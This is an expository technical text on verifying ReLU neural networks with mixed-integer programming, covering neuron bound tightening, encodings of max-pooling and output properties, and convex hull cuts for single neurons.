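The digit classifiers had an average of 634 unstable neurons with interval bounds, 269 with α-CROWN bounds and 102 with MILP bounds. Zhao and colleagues stopped each MILP solve after 30 seconds, so the MILP bounds are not exact.

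Sosnin and Tsay also tested a harder case, in which a network controls a system over several time steps. The system's update rule is linear, so it acts like one more layer, and several steps amount to one very deep network. A well-trained controller brings the system back towards its target, so the true ranges should shrink with each step. In their three-step test, the MILP bounds shrank, while the ranges from every other procedure grew exponentially.

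### Stopping once the sign is known

Many neurons don't need tight bounds. The encoding of a stable neuron contains neither l nor u, so once a cheap method has proved a neuron stable, more accurate bounds would change nothing in it. Tjeng and colleagues use this in a procedure they call progressive bounds tightening. It takes a list of bounding methods, ordered from cheap to expensive, and treats each neuron as follows:

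1. Set l to minus infinity and u to infinity.
2. Compute an upper bound with the cheapest method not yet tried, and keep it if it is lower than u.
3. If u ≤ 0, stop, because the neuron is inactive.
4. Compute a lower bound with the same method, and keep it if it is higher than l.
5. If l ≥ 0, stop, because the neuron is active.
6. Otherwise return to step 2 with the next method. When none is left, treat the neuron as unstable and use the best l and u found.

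Tjeng and colleagues bounded each neuron's input with interval arithmetic, then with linear programs (LPs). On one classifier, this more than halved the average build time compared with using LPs from the start. They suggested that methods requiring an intermediate amount of computation could go between the two steps.

The final encoding is as strong as if the modeller had applied the most computationally demanding method to every neuron. An active neuron may keep a loose upper bound, which can widen the intervals in the next layer, so some neurons there may need an LP that a tighter bound would have made unnecessary. But the LP uses the equation y = s for the active neuron, so the loose bound does not affect its result.

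Zhao and colleagues apply the same rule inside a MILP solve. When maximising s, the solver can stop as soon as its upper bound on s reaches zero, and when minimising s, it can stop as soon as its lower bound exceeds zero. If the neuron is stable, this may happen long before the solver finds the exact optimum.

### Order and parallel work

The neurons within a layer don't feed into one another, so a computer can bound them at the same time. Zhao and colleagues gave each of the 256 neurons in a layer two processor threads. They allowed 30 seconds each for computing the maximum and minimum of each neuron's input, so no layer could take longer than about a minute.

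Bounds are normally computed layer by layer, starting from the input. Interval and linear bounds for one layer depend on the bounds of the previous layer. OBBT needs l and u for every earlier unstable neuron because they appear as coefficients in its constraints. A modeller could compute all of these with interval arithmetic and then run the LPs for every layer at once. The resulting bounds would be valid, but the LPs for deep neurons would contain the large triangles that loose intervals produce. If the layers are processed in order, each LP can use the tighter bounds already found for earlier layers. If the solver keeps all the binary variables and solves each problem to optimality, the tightness of the earlier bounds doesn't affect the result, but tighter bounds still tend to shorten the search.

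### Windows of a few layers

Rolling-horizon OBBT, the method of Zhao and colleagues, keeps the binary variables but limits the number of layers in each MILP. To bound a neuron in layer t, it solves an MILP that exactly encodes only a window of at most H layers ending at t. The values entering the window can vary independently within the ranges already computed for them. After bounding all the neurons in layer t, the method moves the window forward.

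In a network with four hidden layers, interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for the first. With H = 2, the solver bounds layer 2 from the network's inputs, layer 3 from the outputs of layer 1, and layer 4 from the outputs of layer 2. With H = 3, it bounds layers 2 and 3 from the inputs and layer 4 from the outputs of layer 1. With H = 4, every window reaches back to the inputs, so the method becomes full OBBT. With H = 1, the window contains no ReLU, and the method reduces to interval arithmetic.

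The bounds are always valid, and they are exact if the values entering the window can vary independently. Usually they can't, and the method loses any dependencies that arose before the window. In return, the number of binary variables in each MILP no longer grows with depth. Sosnin and Tsay state that, for a fixed width and window length, the total time grows linearly with depth, whereas full OBBT takes exponentially longer.

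The right window length depends on the network. On one digit-classification problem, Zhao and colleagues found that H = 2 proved no neurons stable in the third and fourth layers, while H = 3 proved almost as many stable as full OBBT. Over all 85 problems, the windowed method gave slightly narrower bounds than full OBBT, with an average width of 12.4 compared with 12.9. This is possible only because of the time limit, since the solver gets further on smaller MILPs in 30 seconds. But the final problem's LP relaxation was looser on average with windows, with a bound of −24.8 compared with −0.6 for full OBBT, where a nonnegative bound proves the property.

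Short windows did much worse in Sosnin and Tsay's problems over four time steps, where dependencies extend through the whole sequence. For the six-layer controllers, the gap between the relaxed optimum and the true one averaged about 67,000% with single-layer windows, 5,000% with LPs that covered all earlier layers, and 40% with full MILPs.

### Working back from the output

All the procedures so far carry information forwards from the inputs. When a network is part of a larger optimisation model, that model may also restrict the network's output. For example, in an oil-production model that Grimstad and Andersson studied, a network predicts the pressure at the end of a pipeline, and this pressure must equal a fixed value. Only inputs whose outputs satisfy the restriction matter, so l and u need to be valid only for those inputs and can be tighter.

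Suppose a larger model contains the example network and requires o ≤ 0.5. Since o = max(|x1|, |x2|), both inputs must lie in [−0.5, 0.5], and the bounds on both input sums tighten from [−2, 2] to [−1, 1]. The LP version of OBBT finds these bounds once the modeller adds this constraint. At any given input, the smallest o that the triangles allow is the network's true output, so the constraint excludes the same inputs from the relaxation as from the real network.

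An output condition can also leave the LP bounds unchanged. For example, a verifier might search for a violation by adding the constraint o ≥ 1.5. No input of the real network satisfies this constraint, but the relaxation allows o = 2 at every input in the square, so the LP bounds on the input sums stay at −2 and 2. A MILP with both binary variables has no solution, which proves that no violation exists.

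Grimstad and Andersson give a reason to expect little from working backwards. Let y be a sum of terms wi·xi with positive weights, where each xi lies between li and ui, and suppose that an output condition lowers the upper bound on y by Δ. The largest value of xj that is still possible occurs when all the other terms are as small as they can be. This improves on uj only if

Δ > sum of wi·(ui − li) over all i other than j

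Δ must exceed the combined range of all the other terms. If there are n terms with equal weights and ranges, the condition must remove more than a fraction 1 − 1/n of the range of y, or 99% for 100 terms. Forward tightening has no such threshold, since any improvement in a range that feeds into y also improves a bound on y. They therefore recommend a single pass from the first layer to the last, even when the output has bounds.

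This argument applies to one sum at a time, and a solver that handles all the constraints together can find tighter bounds. Grimstad and Andersson tested ten small random networks whose outputs always stayed within [−1, 1], and narrowed the allowed output in steps until it had to equal 0. With LP-based OBBT, the average width of the neuron bounds fell by less than 0.1%. When they kept the binary variables up to the neuron being bounded and relaxed the rest, it fell by 1.3%. When they kept all the binary variables, including those in later layers, it fell by 24%.

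The gain was larger for the deep pipeline networks in the oil-production model, whose output pressure was fixed. On the same measure, the width was 13.4 with interval arithmetic, 6.3 with LPs, 2.4 with forward-only MILPs limited to 60 seconds each, and 0.7 with full MILPs that included the output condition. The full MILPs took an average of 5,080 seconds per network, compared with 109 for the forward-only MILPs. A modeller can reuse bounds from the full MILPs only while the output condition stays the same or becomes stricter.

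## Encodings of max-pooling, shortcut connections and output properties

Most image classifiers contain more than weighted sums and ReLUs. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input from a small patch of the previous layer. Max-pooling often follows, replacing each block of neighbouring values with the largest. Residual networks add shortcuts, which carry values past one or more layers. A complete encoding has to describe all of these parts, as well as the allowed inputs and the output property, but only some of them need binary variables.

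### A maximum with one binary variable per candidate

Let y = max(x1, …, xm), where each candidate xi lies between li and ui. Tjeng and colleagues give each candidate a binary variable zi, which is 1 for the candidate selected as the maximum:

y ≥ xi for every i

y ≤ xi + (Ui − li)·(1 − zi) for every i

z1 + … + zm = 1

Here Ui is the largest upper bound among the other candidates. If zi = 1, the first two lines give y = xi. Since y is also at least as large as every other candidate, it is the maximum.

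Conversely, suppose the candidates take any values within their bounds and xi is a largest one. Setting zi = 1 and y = xi satisfies the constraints on xi. For any other candidate xj, the upper limit on y is xj + Uj − lj. This is at least Uj because xj ≥ lj, and Uj ≥ ui ≥ y, so y is within the limit. The encoding therefore allows y to equal the maximum and no other value. If two candidates tie for the maximum, either can be selected.

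A max-pooling input that can never be the maximum needs no variable. Let L be the largest of the inputs' lower bounds. The output y is always at least L, so a modeller can drop every input whose upper bound is below L. For example, if four inputs have the ranges [2, 5], [1, 3], [0, 1.5] and [−1, 1.8], then L = 2 and only the first two remain. If the first range were [3.5, 5], only the first input would remain, and the pool would reduce to y = x1.

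Tjeng and colleagues state that a candidate can be dropped if its upper bound is less than or equal to L, but their pseudocode drops it only if the bound is strictly less. The strict version is safer to automate because a program that applied the non-strict rule literally could drop two candidates that both always equal 2. As with ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues apply the slower bounding methods only to candidates that the faster ones have not ruled out.

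*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) gives almost the same encoding, but replaces Ui with the largest upper bound of all the candidates, which loosens the constraint on the candidate with that bound. In the example, the constant for x1 rises from 3 − 2 = 1 to 5 − 2 = 3.

### Building the maximum from ReLUs

A maximum of two numbers needs only one ReLU:

max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2)

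The difference x1 − x2 lies between l1 − u2 and u1 − l2. Substituting these bounds into the big-M constraints gives exactly the encoding of Tjeng and colleagues for two candidates. With four candidates, a modeller can split them into two pairs, take the maximum of each pair, and then take the maximum of the two results, using three ReLUs in total.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* describes how to rewrite max-pooling with ReLUs for Reluplex, which did not support max-pooling. The rewrite adds a second ReLU for each pair of inputs, ReLU(x2 − l2), to carry x2 through the layer. This ReLU is always active, so it would need no binary variable in a MILP. *CAPM* (2024), an incomplete verifier, also rewrites max-pooling with ReLUs before relaxing it.

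The pairwise encoding uses three binary variables. The encoding with four effectively has three as well, because the four must add up to 1 and any three determine the last. A modeller could also number the candidates in binary, using just two variables, p and q. The first candidate would then have the constraint y ≤ x1 + (U1 − l1)·(p + q), and the others would have similar ones.

The encodings differ more in tightness. The table gives the largest y that each LP relaxation allows when all four inputs are 0 and the true maximum is therefore 0. In pool A, every input ranges over [0, 1]. In pool B, x1 and x2 range over [0, 10], and x3 and x4 range over [0, 1].

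| Encoding | Binary variables | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per candidate, Tjeng and colleagues | 4 | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| Pairwise ReLUs | 3 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Candidates numbered in binary | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| One per candidate, Anderson and colleagues | 4 | 0.75 | 5 |

In pool A, adding the four upper limits of Tjeng and colleagues gives 4y ≤ x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + 3, so y ≤ 0.75 at this point. With pairwise ReLUs, the relaxation allows each first-round maximum to be 0.5 and the final ReLU to add another 0.5, so y can reach 1. This limit is no better than the known upper bound on the inputs.

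In pool B, the pairwise encoding is tighter. The first encoding uses the constant 10 for every candidate, even though x3 and x4 never exceed 1. The pairwise encoding compares x3 with x4 over a narrow range. Pairing x1 with x3 and x2 with x4 would raise the pairwise encoding's value from 5.5 to about 5.9.

Anderson and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the constant depend on which candidate wins. When the candidates vary independently, their upper limits are

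y ≤ xi + sum of (uk − li)·zk over all k other than i

If x3 is the maximum in pool B, the limit on y now exceeds x1 by 1 instead of 10. They also give a larger family of inequalities that makes the encoding sharp. One of them is y ≤ x1 + x2 + x3 + x4, which is valid here because every lower bound is 0. It lowers the relaxed value to the true one at this point.

Bound propagation usually needs a single linear upper bound on y instead. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) builds one from the candidate xi with the largest upper bound and the second-largest upper bound, uj. If li ≥ uj, then xi always wins and y ≤ xi is exact. Otherwise the bound is

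y ≤ uj + (ui − uj)·(xi − li)/(ui − li)

For the pool left with ranges [2, 5] and [1, 3] after pruning, this gives y ≤ 3 + 2(x1 − 2)/3. For pools A and B it gives only the constant bounds y ≤ 1 and y ≤ 10, because the two largest input upper bounds in each pool are equal.

The order of operations also affects the number of binary variables. *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2018) studies networks in which a ReLU follows each convolution and max-pooling comes afterwards. Encoding a four-input pool in this order can take four binary variables for the ReLUs and three more for the maximum. But a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so taking the maximum first and applying one ReLU to the result gives the same output with at most four binary variables.

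### Layers that need no binary variables

Several common layers compute fixed weighted sums, so linear equations describe them exactly. A convolution applies the same weights to every patch of its input, and average pooling uses equal weights. Huchette and colleagues treat convolutional networks as feedforward networks in which many weights are zero and others repeat.

Sharing weights does not reduce the number of ReLUs, because each patch produces its own input sum. In the architecture that Anderson and colleagues tested, the first convolution applies four filters at 13 × 13 positions, so it has 676 ReLUs. The second convolution has no ReLUs and therefore adds no binary variables.

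Batch normalisation rescales a neuron's input sum s using a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. During training, these depend on the other examples in the batch. At test time they are constants, and the layer computes

γ·(s − μ)/σ + β

where γ and β are also constants that training has fixed. Since s = w·h + b, a modeller can remove the layer entirely by changing the weights to γw/σ and the bias to γ(b − μ)/σ + β. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, is also linear at test time.

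A residual shortcut adds an earlier value to a later sum. The result is still a linear equation, such as s = w·h + b + g, where g is the output of a neuron several layers back. Huchette and colleagues note that extra neurons could instead pass g through the intermediate layers, making the network an ordinary layered one. These extra neurons are stable if g is never negative; otherwise, the modeller can subtract g's lower bound first and add it back at the end.

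### Shortcuts and neuron bounds

A shortcut makes neuron bounds harder to compute, because the same value reaches a neuron by two routes. Suppose h lies in [−1, 1] and a block with a shortcut computes h − ReLU(h). This equals min(h, 0), so its range is [−1, 0]. Interval arithmetic treats h and ReLU(h) as independent, with ranges [−1, 1] and [0, 1], and gives [−2, 1].

The pairwise formula for a maximum causes the same problem, since x2 appears both directly and inside the ReLU. For x1 and x2 in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives the formula a range of [0, 2], so it is better to compute the bounds of a maximum directly from those of its candidates.

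An LP over the whole block preserves the dependence of both routes on the same h. The triangle gives ReLU(h) ≥ 0, ReLU(h) ≥ h and ReLU(h) ≤ (h + 1)/2, which imply the exact range [−1, 0]. Backward substitution can also find this range if it adds the coefficients of h from both routes before applying the bounds on h. With the lower line ReLU(h) ≥ αh, the upper bound is the maximum of (1 − α)h, which is 0 for α = 1 but 1 for α = 0. In the windowed method of Zhao and colleagues, a window that starts partway along a shortcut would lose this shared dependence on h.

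### When any wrong class will do

A classifier fails on an image of class i if some other class scores at least as high as class i. With ten classes, it fails if at least one of nine inequalities holds. All constraints in a MILP must hold at once, so expressing this "or" requires either several MILPs or extra binary variables.

The opposite case is easier to encode. Suppose the property is that score 3 or score 8 always exceeds a threshold. A violation requires both scores to be at or below the threshold, and two linear constraints express this without any binary variable.

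For the classifier, the simplest approach is to repeat the earlier single-class test for each wrong class k, solving a separate MILP that maximises ok − oi, the score of class k minus that of class i. The image is robust if all nine maxima are negative. These MILPs need no binary variables beyond those of the network, can reuse the same neuron bounds and can be solved in parallel, but each search may have to branch on the same neurons again.

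Alternatively, a single MILP can include a selector binary tk for each wrong class:

ok ≥ oi − Mk·(1 − tk) for every wrong class k, with the tk adding up to 1

Here Mk is an upper bound on oi − ok. The selected class must score at least as high as class i, and the constraints for the other classes have no effect. If this MILP has no solution, the image is robust.

The third approach computes the highest score y among the wrong classes with the maximum encoding and maximises y − oi. The optimal value also gives the size of the worst violation or, if there is none, the remaining margin. The constraints y ≥ ok are unnecessary here because the objective makes y as large as possible.

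A combined MILP searches for every class at once, but its relaxation can be weaker. Suppose two wrong classes both have Mk = 5, and after some branching each scores at least 1 below class i everywhere. With a separate relaxation for each class, we would discard this subproblem. With t1 = t2 = 0.5, the combined constraints require only that each wrong class score at most 2.5 below class i, so the relaxation may still have a solution.

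A tutorial for MIPVerify, the verifier that Tjeng and colleagues released, compares separate and joint searches on one image of a 7. The task was to find the smallest change to the image that produces a given wrong answer, where the size of a change is the largest change to any pixel.

| Allowed wrong answers | Smallest change | Solve time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.104 | 532 |
| 9 | 0.046 | 45 |
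| 8 or 9 | 0.046 | 24 |
| Any | 0.046 | 102 |

The joint search for 8 or 9 took far less time than the two separate searches, probably because once the solver finds an altered image classified as 9, it can discard every candidate for 8 that is farther from the original. A separate search for 8 could use the same cutoff if it ran after the search for 9. According to the tutorial, joint searches are typically at least as fast as the separate ones combined, but this example covers only one image and one small network.

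Tjeng and colleagues use bounds on the class scores to rule out some classes before the search starts. If the upper bound on a class's score is below the lower bound on another class's score, that class can never have the highest score, so they drop it. This applies their pruning rule for maxima to the output layer.

Bounding the difference between two scores can eliminate more classes than comparing their separate ranges. Suppose the right class scores 3h + 2 and a wrong class scores 3h + 1, with h between 0 and 2. Their ranges, [2, 8] and [1, 7], overlap, but the wrong class always scores 1 lower. A verifier finds this by treating the difference between the scores as one additional neuron, so that the terms in h cancel.

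Ties between output classes need a convention because MILP constraints can't contain strict inequalities. According to MIPVerify's documentation page *Single Image*, the verifier counts a tie as a successful attack by default, and ties can occur particularly when it searches for the closest adversarial example. Users can set a margin by which the wrong class's output must exceed all others. They can also search for the input with the largest violation instead of the closest one.

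### Sets of inputs

If the allowed inputs form several separate polyhedra, the modeller can again solve one MILP for each. The neuron bounds then need to hold only within one polyhedron, which makes them tighter. To search all of them in one MILP, a modeller can use a technique due to Balas, which Anderson and colleagues apply to the pieces of a maximum. If polyhedron k is bounded and consists of the points with Ak·x ≤ bk, the constraints are

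x = x(1) + … + x(K)

Ak·x(k) ≤ bk·zk for every k, with the binary variables zk adding up to 1

When zk = 0, x(k) must be zero because the polyhedron is bounded. The copy with zk = 1 therefore equals x and lies in its polyhedron. The relaxation allows exactly the convex hull of the union, but the model needs a copy of the whole input for each polyhedron.

An input set can also describe a natural change to an image. Kouvaros and Lomuscio add such changes as extra layers before the network. To change contrast and brightness, they replace each pixel p with μp + ν, where μ and ν are bounded variables. This expression is linear in μ and ν because p is a known number from the original image.

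They argue that a box around the image describes such changes badly. In their example, a brightened digit differed from the original by 17.16 in its most altered pixel, and a digit covered in noise by only 16.02. Any box around the original that contains the brightened digit therefore also contains the noisy one, although a classifier might reasonably treat them differently. MIPVerify handles blurring similarly, with the weights of the blur as variables.

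### Distances

A verifier can look for the misclassified input x′ closest to an image x, instead of fixing the size of the change. Three common distances are l1, the sum of the absolute pixel changes; l2, the straight-line distance; and l∞, the largest absolute change. If two pixels change by 0.3 and −0.4, these distances are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4.

For l∞, the modeller adds one variable e and minimises it, subject to

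e ≥ x′j − xj and e ≥ xj − x′j for every pixel j

For l1, each pixel has its own variable with the same two constraints, and the objective is their sum. Neither distance needs binary variables, because minimisation lowers each variable to the true absolute value. Requiring x′ to be at least some distance from x would need them, because the allowed inputs would surround a hole and no longer form a convex set.

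For l2, the objective is the sum of (x′j − xj)², which has the same minimiser as the distance. This objective needs no additional variables but is quadratic, so the problem is no longer a MILP and requires a solver for mixed-integer quadratic programs. Limiting the l2 distance to ε, rather than minimising it, adds a quadratic constraint.

The MIPVerify tutorial gives results for all three distances, for changing the same 7 into a 9:

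| Distance | Smallest value | Solve time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 0.046 | 43 |
| l1 | 4.64 | 56 |
| l2 | 0.705 | 815 |

In these runs each pixel could take any valid value, so the neuron bounds had to hold for every possible image. Limiting the search to a box around the original image tightens these bounds. For l∞, a box of size 0.05, just above the true distance, cut the total time from between 41 and 47 seconds to 14 seconds. With a box of size 0.03, the solver proved in 0.6 seconds that no image inside it was misclassified as a 9.

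## The convex hull of a single ReLU neuron

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a ReLU that uses only the neuron's input sum s and its bounds. But a neuron usually has many inputs, and a relaxation can also use their individual values. Anderson and colleagues derived the tightest relaxation that does so and an encoding that achieves it. They assume that each input xi lies between known limits ai and ci, so the allowed inputs form a box. These limits come from the verification question in the first layer and from bounds on the outputs of earlier neurons in later layers.

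### A counterexample with two inputs

Their example is the neuron y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5), with both inputs in [0, 1]. The input sum ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so the upper big-M constraints are

y ≤ 0.5z

y ≤ x1 + x2 − 1.5z

At the input (1, 0), the sum is −0.5 and the neuron outputs 0, but both constraints allow y = 0.25 when z = 0.5. The convex hull of the neuron's graph, in the space of x1, x2 and y, allows only y = 0 at this input. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of points on the graph, and (1, 0) is a corner of the square, so it is not an average of other inputs.

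Eliminating z gives the upper edge of the triangle, y ≤ (x1 + x2)/4, which limits y to 0.25 for every input with x1 + x2 = 1. This limit is correct at (0.5, 0.5), because that input is halfway between (0, 0), where the output is 0, and (1, 1), where it is 0.5. At (1, 0) it is too high, since the hull's upper limits are y ≤ x1/2 and y ≤ x2/2, and the second limits y to 0. The triangle's limit is the average of these two, so it exceeds the hull's by |x1 − x2|/4, which is zero when x1 = x2 and largest at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

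The gap can grow with the number of inputs. If a neuron adds an even number n of inputs, each between −γ and γ, the sum s lies between −γn and γn. When the inputs alternate between γ and −γ, s is 0. This point is a corner of the box, so the hull allows only y = 0, but the triangle allows y = γn/2. For 784 inputs in [−1, 1], the gap is 392. The range of s grows at the same rate, so the gap is always half of the upper bound u. The first neuron of the example network, y1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), is the case with n = 2 and γ = 1. At (1, −1), its triangle allows y1 = 1, although the real output is 0.

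### An ideal encoding that copies the inputs

The graph of a neuron consists of an inactive piece, where s ≤ 0 and y = 0, and an active piece, where s ≥ 0 and y = s. Both are polyhedra, so a modeller can apply Balas's technique from the previous section and give each piece its own copy of the inputs. Let x(0) be the copy for the inactive piece and x(1) the copy for the active piece. The constraints are

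x = x(0) + x(1)

w·x(0) + b·(1 − z) ≤ 0

y = w·x(1) + b·z and y ≥ 0

ai·(1 − z) ≤ xi(0) ≤ ci·(1 − z) for every i

ai·z ≤ xi(1) ≤ ci·z for every i

As before, one copy must be zero and the other must equal x. The constraints then require s ≤ 0 and y = 0 when z = 0, and y = s ≥ 0 when z = 1, so the encoding is exact.

When z is fractional, x(0)/(1 − z) and x(1)/z are both inputs in the box, with s ≤ 0 at the first and s ≥ 0 at the second. The constraints make x the weighted average of these two inputs, with weights 1 − z and z, and make y the same weighted average of their outputs. The relaxation contains only averages of points on the graph, so it projects onto the convex hull. Every relaxed solution with a fractional z lies between a solution with z = 0 and one with z = 1, so every corner has z = 0 or z = 1, which makes the encoding ideal.

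In the counterexample, the input (1, 0) is an average of two inputs in the square only if both are (1, 0). The neuron is inactive there, so the constraints force both z and y to be 0.

This encoding, which integer programmers call the "multiple choice" formulation, needs many more variables than big-M because it adds a copy of each neuron's inputs. (The second copy is unnecessary, because it equals x minus the first.) In a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 unstable neurons each, big-M has 984 continuous variables for the inputs and neuron outputs, while this encoding has 89,384. Anderson and colleagues also cite a folklore observation that such formulations often perform worse than expected in branch and bound. They suggest that the block structure causes degeneracy, in which the simplex method, the usual algorithm for these LPs, can take many steps without improving the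 objective.

### One inequality for each subset of inputs

Anderson and colleagues achieve the same strength without the copies. For given values of x and z, they maximise y = w·x(1) + b·z. A box limits each input separately, so they can maximise each term wi·xi(1) on its own.

Let pi be the end of the range of xi where wi·xi is smallest, and qi the end where it is largest. If wi is positive, then pi = ai and qi = ci. If wi is negative, the two are swapped. The limits on xi(1) give

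wi·xi(1) ≤ wi·qi·z

and the limits on xi(0), which equals xi − xi(1), give

wi·xi(1) ≤ wi·(xi − pi·(1 − z))

The largest possible value of the term is the smaller of these two right-hand sides. A linear inequality can use only one of them for each input, so there is one inequality for each way of choosing. Let I be the set of inputs for which we choose the limit that contains xi. The result is

y ≤ (sum of wi·(xi − pi·(1 − z)) over i in I) + (b + sum of wi·qi over i not in I)·z

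This becomes shorter if we write s(I) for the input sum when every input in I equals pi and every other input equals qi:

y ≤ (sum of wi·(xi − pi) over i in I) + s(I)·z

Each inequality is valid. If z = 0, then y is 0 and the right-hand side is a sum of nonnegative terms. If z = 1, the right-hand side is the largest value the input sum could take with the inputs in I held fixed, so it is at least s.

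The complete encoding consists of these inequalities for all subsets I, together with y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, the limits on the inputs, and the requirement that z be 0 or 1. Anderson and colleagues prove that this encoding is ideal. The derivation can omit the sign conditions on the two copies because, if the largest y satisfies y ≥ 0 and y ≥ s, the copies that attain it satisfy both sign conditions.

The big-M encoding keeps just two of these upper inequalities. When I is empty, s(I) = u and the inequality is y ≤ u·z. When I contains every input, s(I) = l and it becomes y ≤ s − l·(1 − z). In the counterexample, both weights are 1, p1 = p2 = 0 and q1 = q2 = 1, which gives four inequalities:

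| Subset I | s(I) | Inequality | Limit on y at (1, 0) with z = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.5 | y ≤ 0.5z | 0.25 |
| {1} | −0.5 | y ≤ x1 − 0.5z | 0.75 |
| {2} | −0.5 | y ≤ x2 − 0.5z | −0.25 |
| {1, 2} | −1.5 | y ≤ x1 + x2 − 1.5z | 0.25 |

The inequality for {2} conflicts with y ≥ 0 at this point, so it removes the bad solution. Changing z cannot restore it, because adding y ≤ 0.5z to y ≤ x2 − 0.5z gives 2y ≤ x2. This is the hull's limit y ≤ x2/2, which together with y ≥ 0 forces y to be 0 at (1, 0).

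Anderson and colleagues prove that if the neuron is unstable and all its weights are nonzero, each of the inequalities defines a face of the relaxation, so none is redundant. A neuron with n inputs therefore needs 2^n upper inequalities. This is more than a million for 20 inputs, and too many to write down for a typical neuron.

### Finding the most violated inequality

A solver can start with the big-M encoding, solve the LP relaxation, and then look for an inequality that the LP solution violates, so it doesn't need the whole list of inequalities. Integer programmers call this search "separation" because the inequality separates the fractional solution from the integer-feasible ones.

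All 2^n inequalities have y on the left, so the most violated one has the smallest right-hand side. Each input contributes one of two terms to that side, and the choice for one input has no effect on the others. The solver can therefore choose the smaller term for each input. To do this, it computes how far the input has moved from pi towards qi,

ti = (xi − pi)/(qi − pi)

and puts input i into I exactly when ti < z. If the resulting inequality holds, so do all the others. For a neuron with 784 inputs, this takes 784 comparisons, although there are about 10^236 inequalities.

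Suppose an LP maximises y − 0.4·x2 in the counterexample. With the big-M constraints, the optimum is 0.25, at (1, 0) with y = 0.25 and z = 0.5. At this point t1 = 1 and t2 = 0, so the rule gives I = {2}. After the solver adds the cut y ≤ x2 − 0.5z, the optimum falls to 0.1, at (1, 1) with y = 0.5 and z = 1. This is the true maximum, so the solver does not need to branch.

For a whole network, the solver repeats this check for every unstable neuron, adds the violated inequalities, and solves the LP again. Anderson and colleagues implemented this as a callback, a user-written function that Gurobi runs during its search. On one small network, their method solved verification problems about seven times faster on average than the big-M encoding with Gurobi's default cuts.

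### The hull without the binary variable

A verifier that only needs a relaxation can eliminate z, as it can with the triangle. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting hull in terms of x and y alone.

To see where it comes from, take a subset I with s(I) ≥ 0 and an input h outside it such that adding h makes the value negative, so s(I ∪ {h}) < 0. As z grows, the limit for I rises or stays level, and the limit for I ∪ {h} falls. The two meet at z = (xh − ph)/(qh − ph), which gives

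y ≤ (sum of wi·(xi − pi) over i in I) + s(I)·(xh − ph)/(qh − ph)

There is one such inequality for each suitable pair of I and h. These inequalities, together with y ≥ 0, y ≥ s and the limits on the inputs, describe the convex hull exactly. In the counterexample, I must be empty, and h = 1 and h = 2 give the limits x1/2 and x2/2 found earlier. In general, a neuron with d nonzero weights has at least d upper inequalities and at most ⌈d/2⌉·C(d, ⌈d/2⌉), where ⌈d/2⌉ is d/2 rounded up. For d = 10, that is between 10 and 1,260 inequalities.

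The tightest inequality at a given x is again easy to find by sorting the inputs by ti, from smallest to largest, and adding them to I in that order for as long as s(I) stays at zero or above. The first input that would make s(I) negative is h. At (0.6, 0.3) in the counterexample, x2 comes first, and adding it would lower s(I) from 0.5 to −0.5. So I is empty, h = 2, and y is at most 0.15, compared with 0.225 for the triangle. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also give a version that avoids the full sort and takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

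The order matters because the hull's upper surface over the square consists of two flat pieces that meet along the diagonal x1 = x2. Where x1 ≥ x2, the surface is the plane through the neuron's outputs at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). With n inputs, the box splits into n! regions, one for each order of the values ti, although many produce the same inequality.

Because separation is fast, solving an LP that contains the exact hulls of all the neurons is possible in polynomial time if the weights and biases are rational, despite the exponential number of inequalities. This version of the hull is no tighter than the relaxation of Anderson and colleagues' encoding, but bound propagation, which works only with the inputs and outputs of neurons, can use its inequalities directly.

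### Other input regions and maximum functions

Linear constraints, say A·x ≤ c, may also link the inputs to one another. In the encoding with copies, the modeller then replaces the limits on each copy with A·x(0) ≤ c·(1 − z) and A·x(1) ≤ c·z, and the encoding remains ideal if the region is bounded.

Removing the copies is harder, because the terms wi·xi(1) can no longer be maximised separately. Anderson and colleagues use LP duality to obtain one inequality for every vector α of n numbers:

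y ≤ α·x + (b + M1)·z + M0·(1 − z)

Here M1 is the largest value of (w − α)·x′ over all allowed inputs x′, and M0 is the largest value of −α·x′. For a box, we need only consider vectors α in which each αi is wi or 0, and these give the subset inequalities. For a general polyhedron, finding the most violated inequality requires searching over α and solving LPs over the input region at each step. The search can stop early because every α gives a valid cut.

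In a case between these two, the inputs fall into groups that each add up to 1. For example, a network that reads a DNA sequence may use four inputs for each position, exactly one of which equals 1, to indicate the base. The ideal encoding has an inequality for each way of choosing one input from every group, but finding the most violated one still takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

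The duality argument also covers the maximum of d affine functions of the same inputs. A ReLU is the case d = 2, with functions s and 0. When the input domain is a box, each input has d possible coefficients, one from each function, instead of the two choices wi and 0. This gives up to d^n upper inequalities, and finding the most violated one takes time proportional to n·d once the weights have been sorted.

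With three or more functions, these inequalities make the encoding sharp but not necessarily ideal. The encoding stays sharp when the solver fixes any of the binary variables, which Anderson and colleagues call being "hereditarily sharp", so every branch-and-bound subproblem keeps the tightest relaxation of that maximum. An ideal encoding would require computing each function's coefficients over only the part of the box where that function is the largest. These parts can have slanted sides, so computing the coefficients generally requires solving LPs.

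### The convex relaxation barrier

Before these cuts were used in bound propagation, single-neuron relaxations seemed to have a fixed limit. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied methods, including Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly, that replace each equation y = ReLU(s) with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound on y, both functions of s. Given the same neuron bounds, none of these methods can give tighter results than the LP that uses the full triangle for every neuron.

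Some verifiers instead use Lagrangian duality, which removes constraints from a problem and adds a penalty to the objective for violating them. Any choice of penalties gives a valid bound, and the verifier searches for the penalties that give the best one. Salman and colleagues proved that the best bound this approach can give is exactly the optimum of the triangle LP, even when it is applied to the original problem with the ReLU equations intact.

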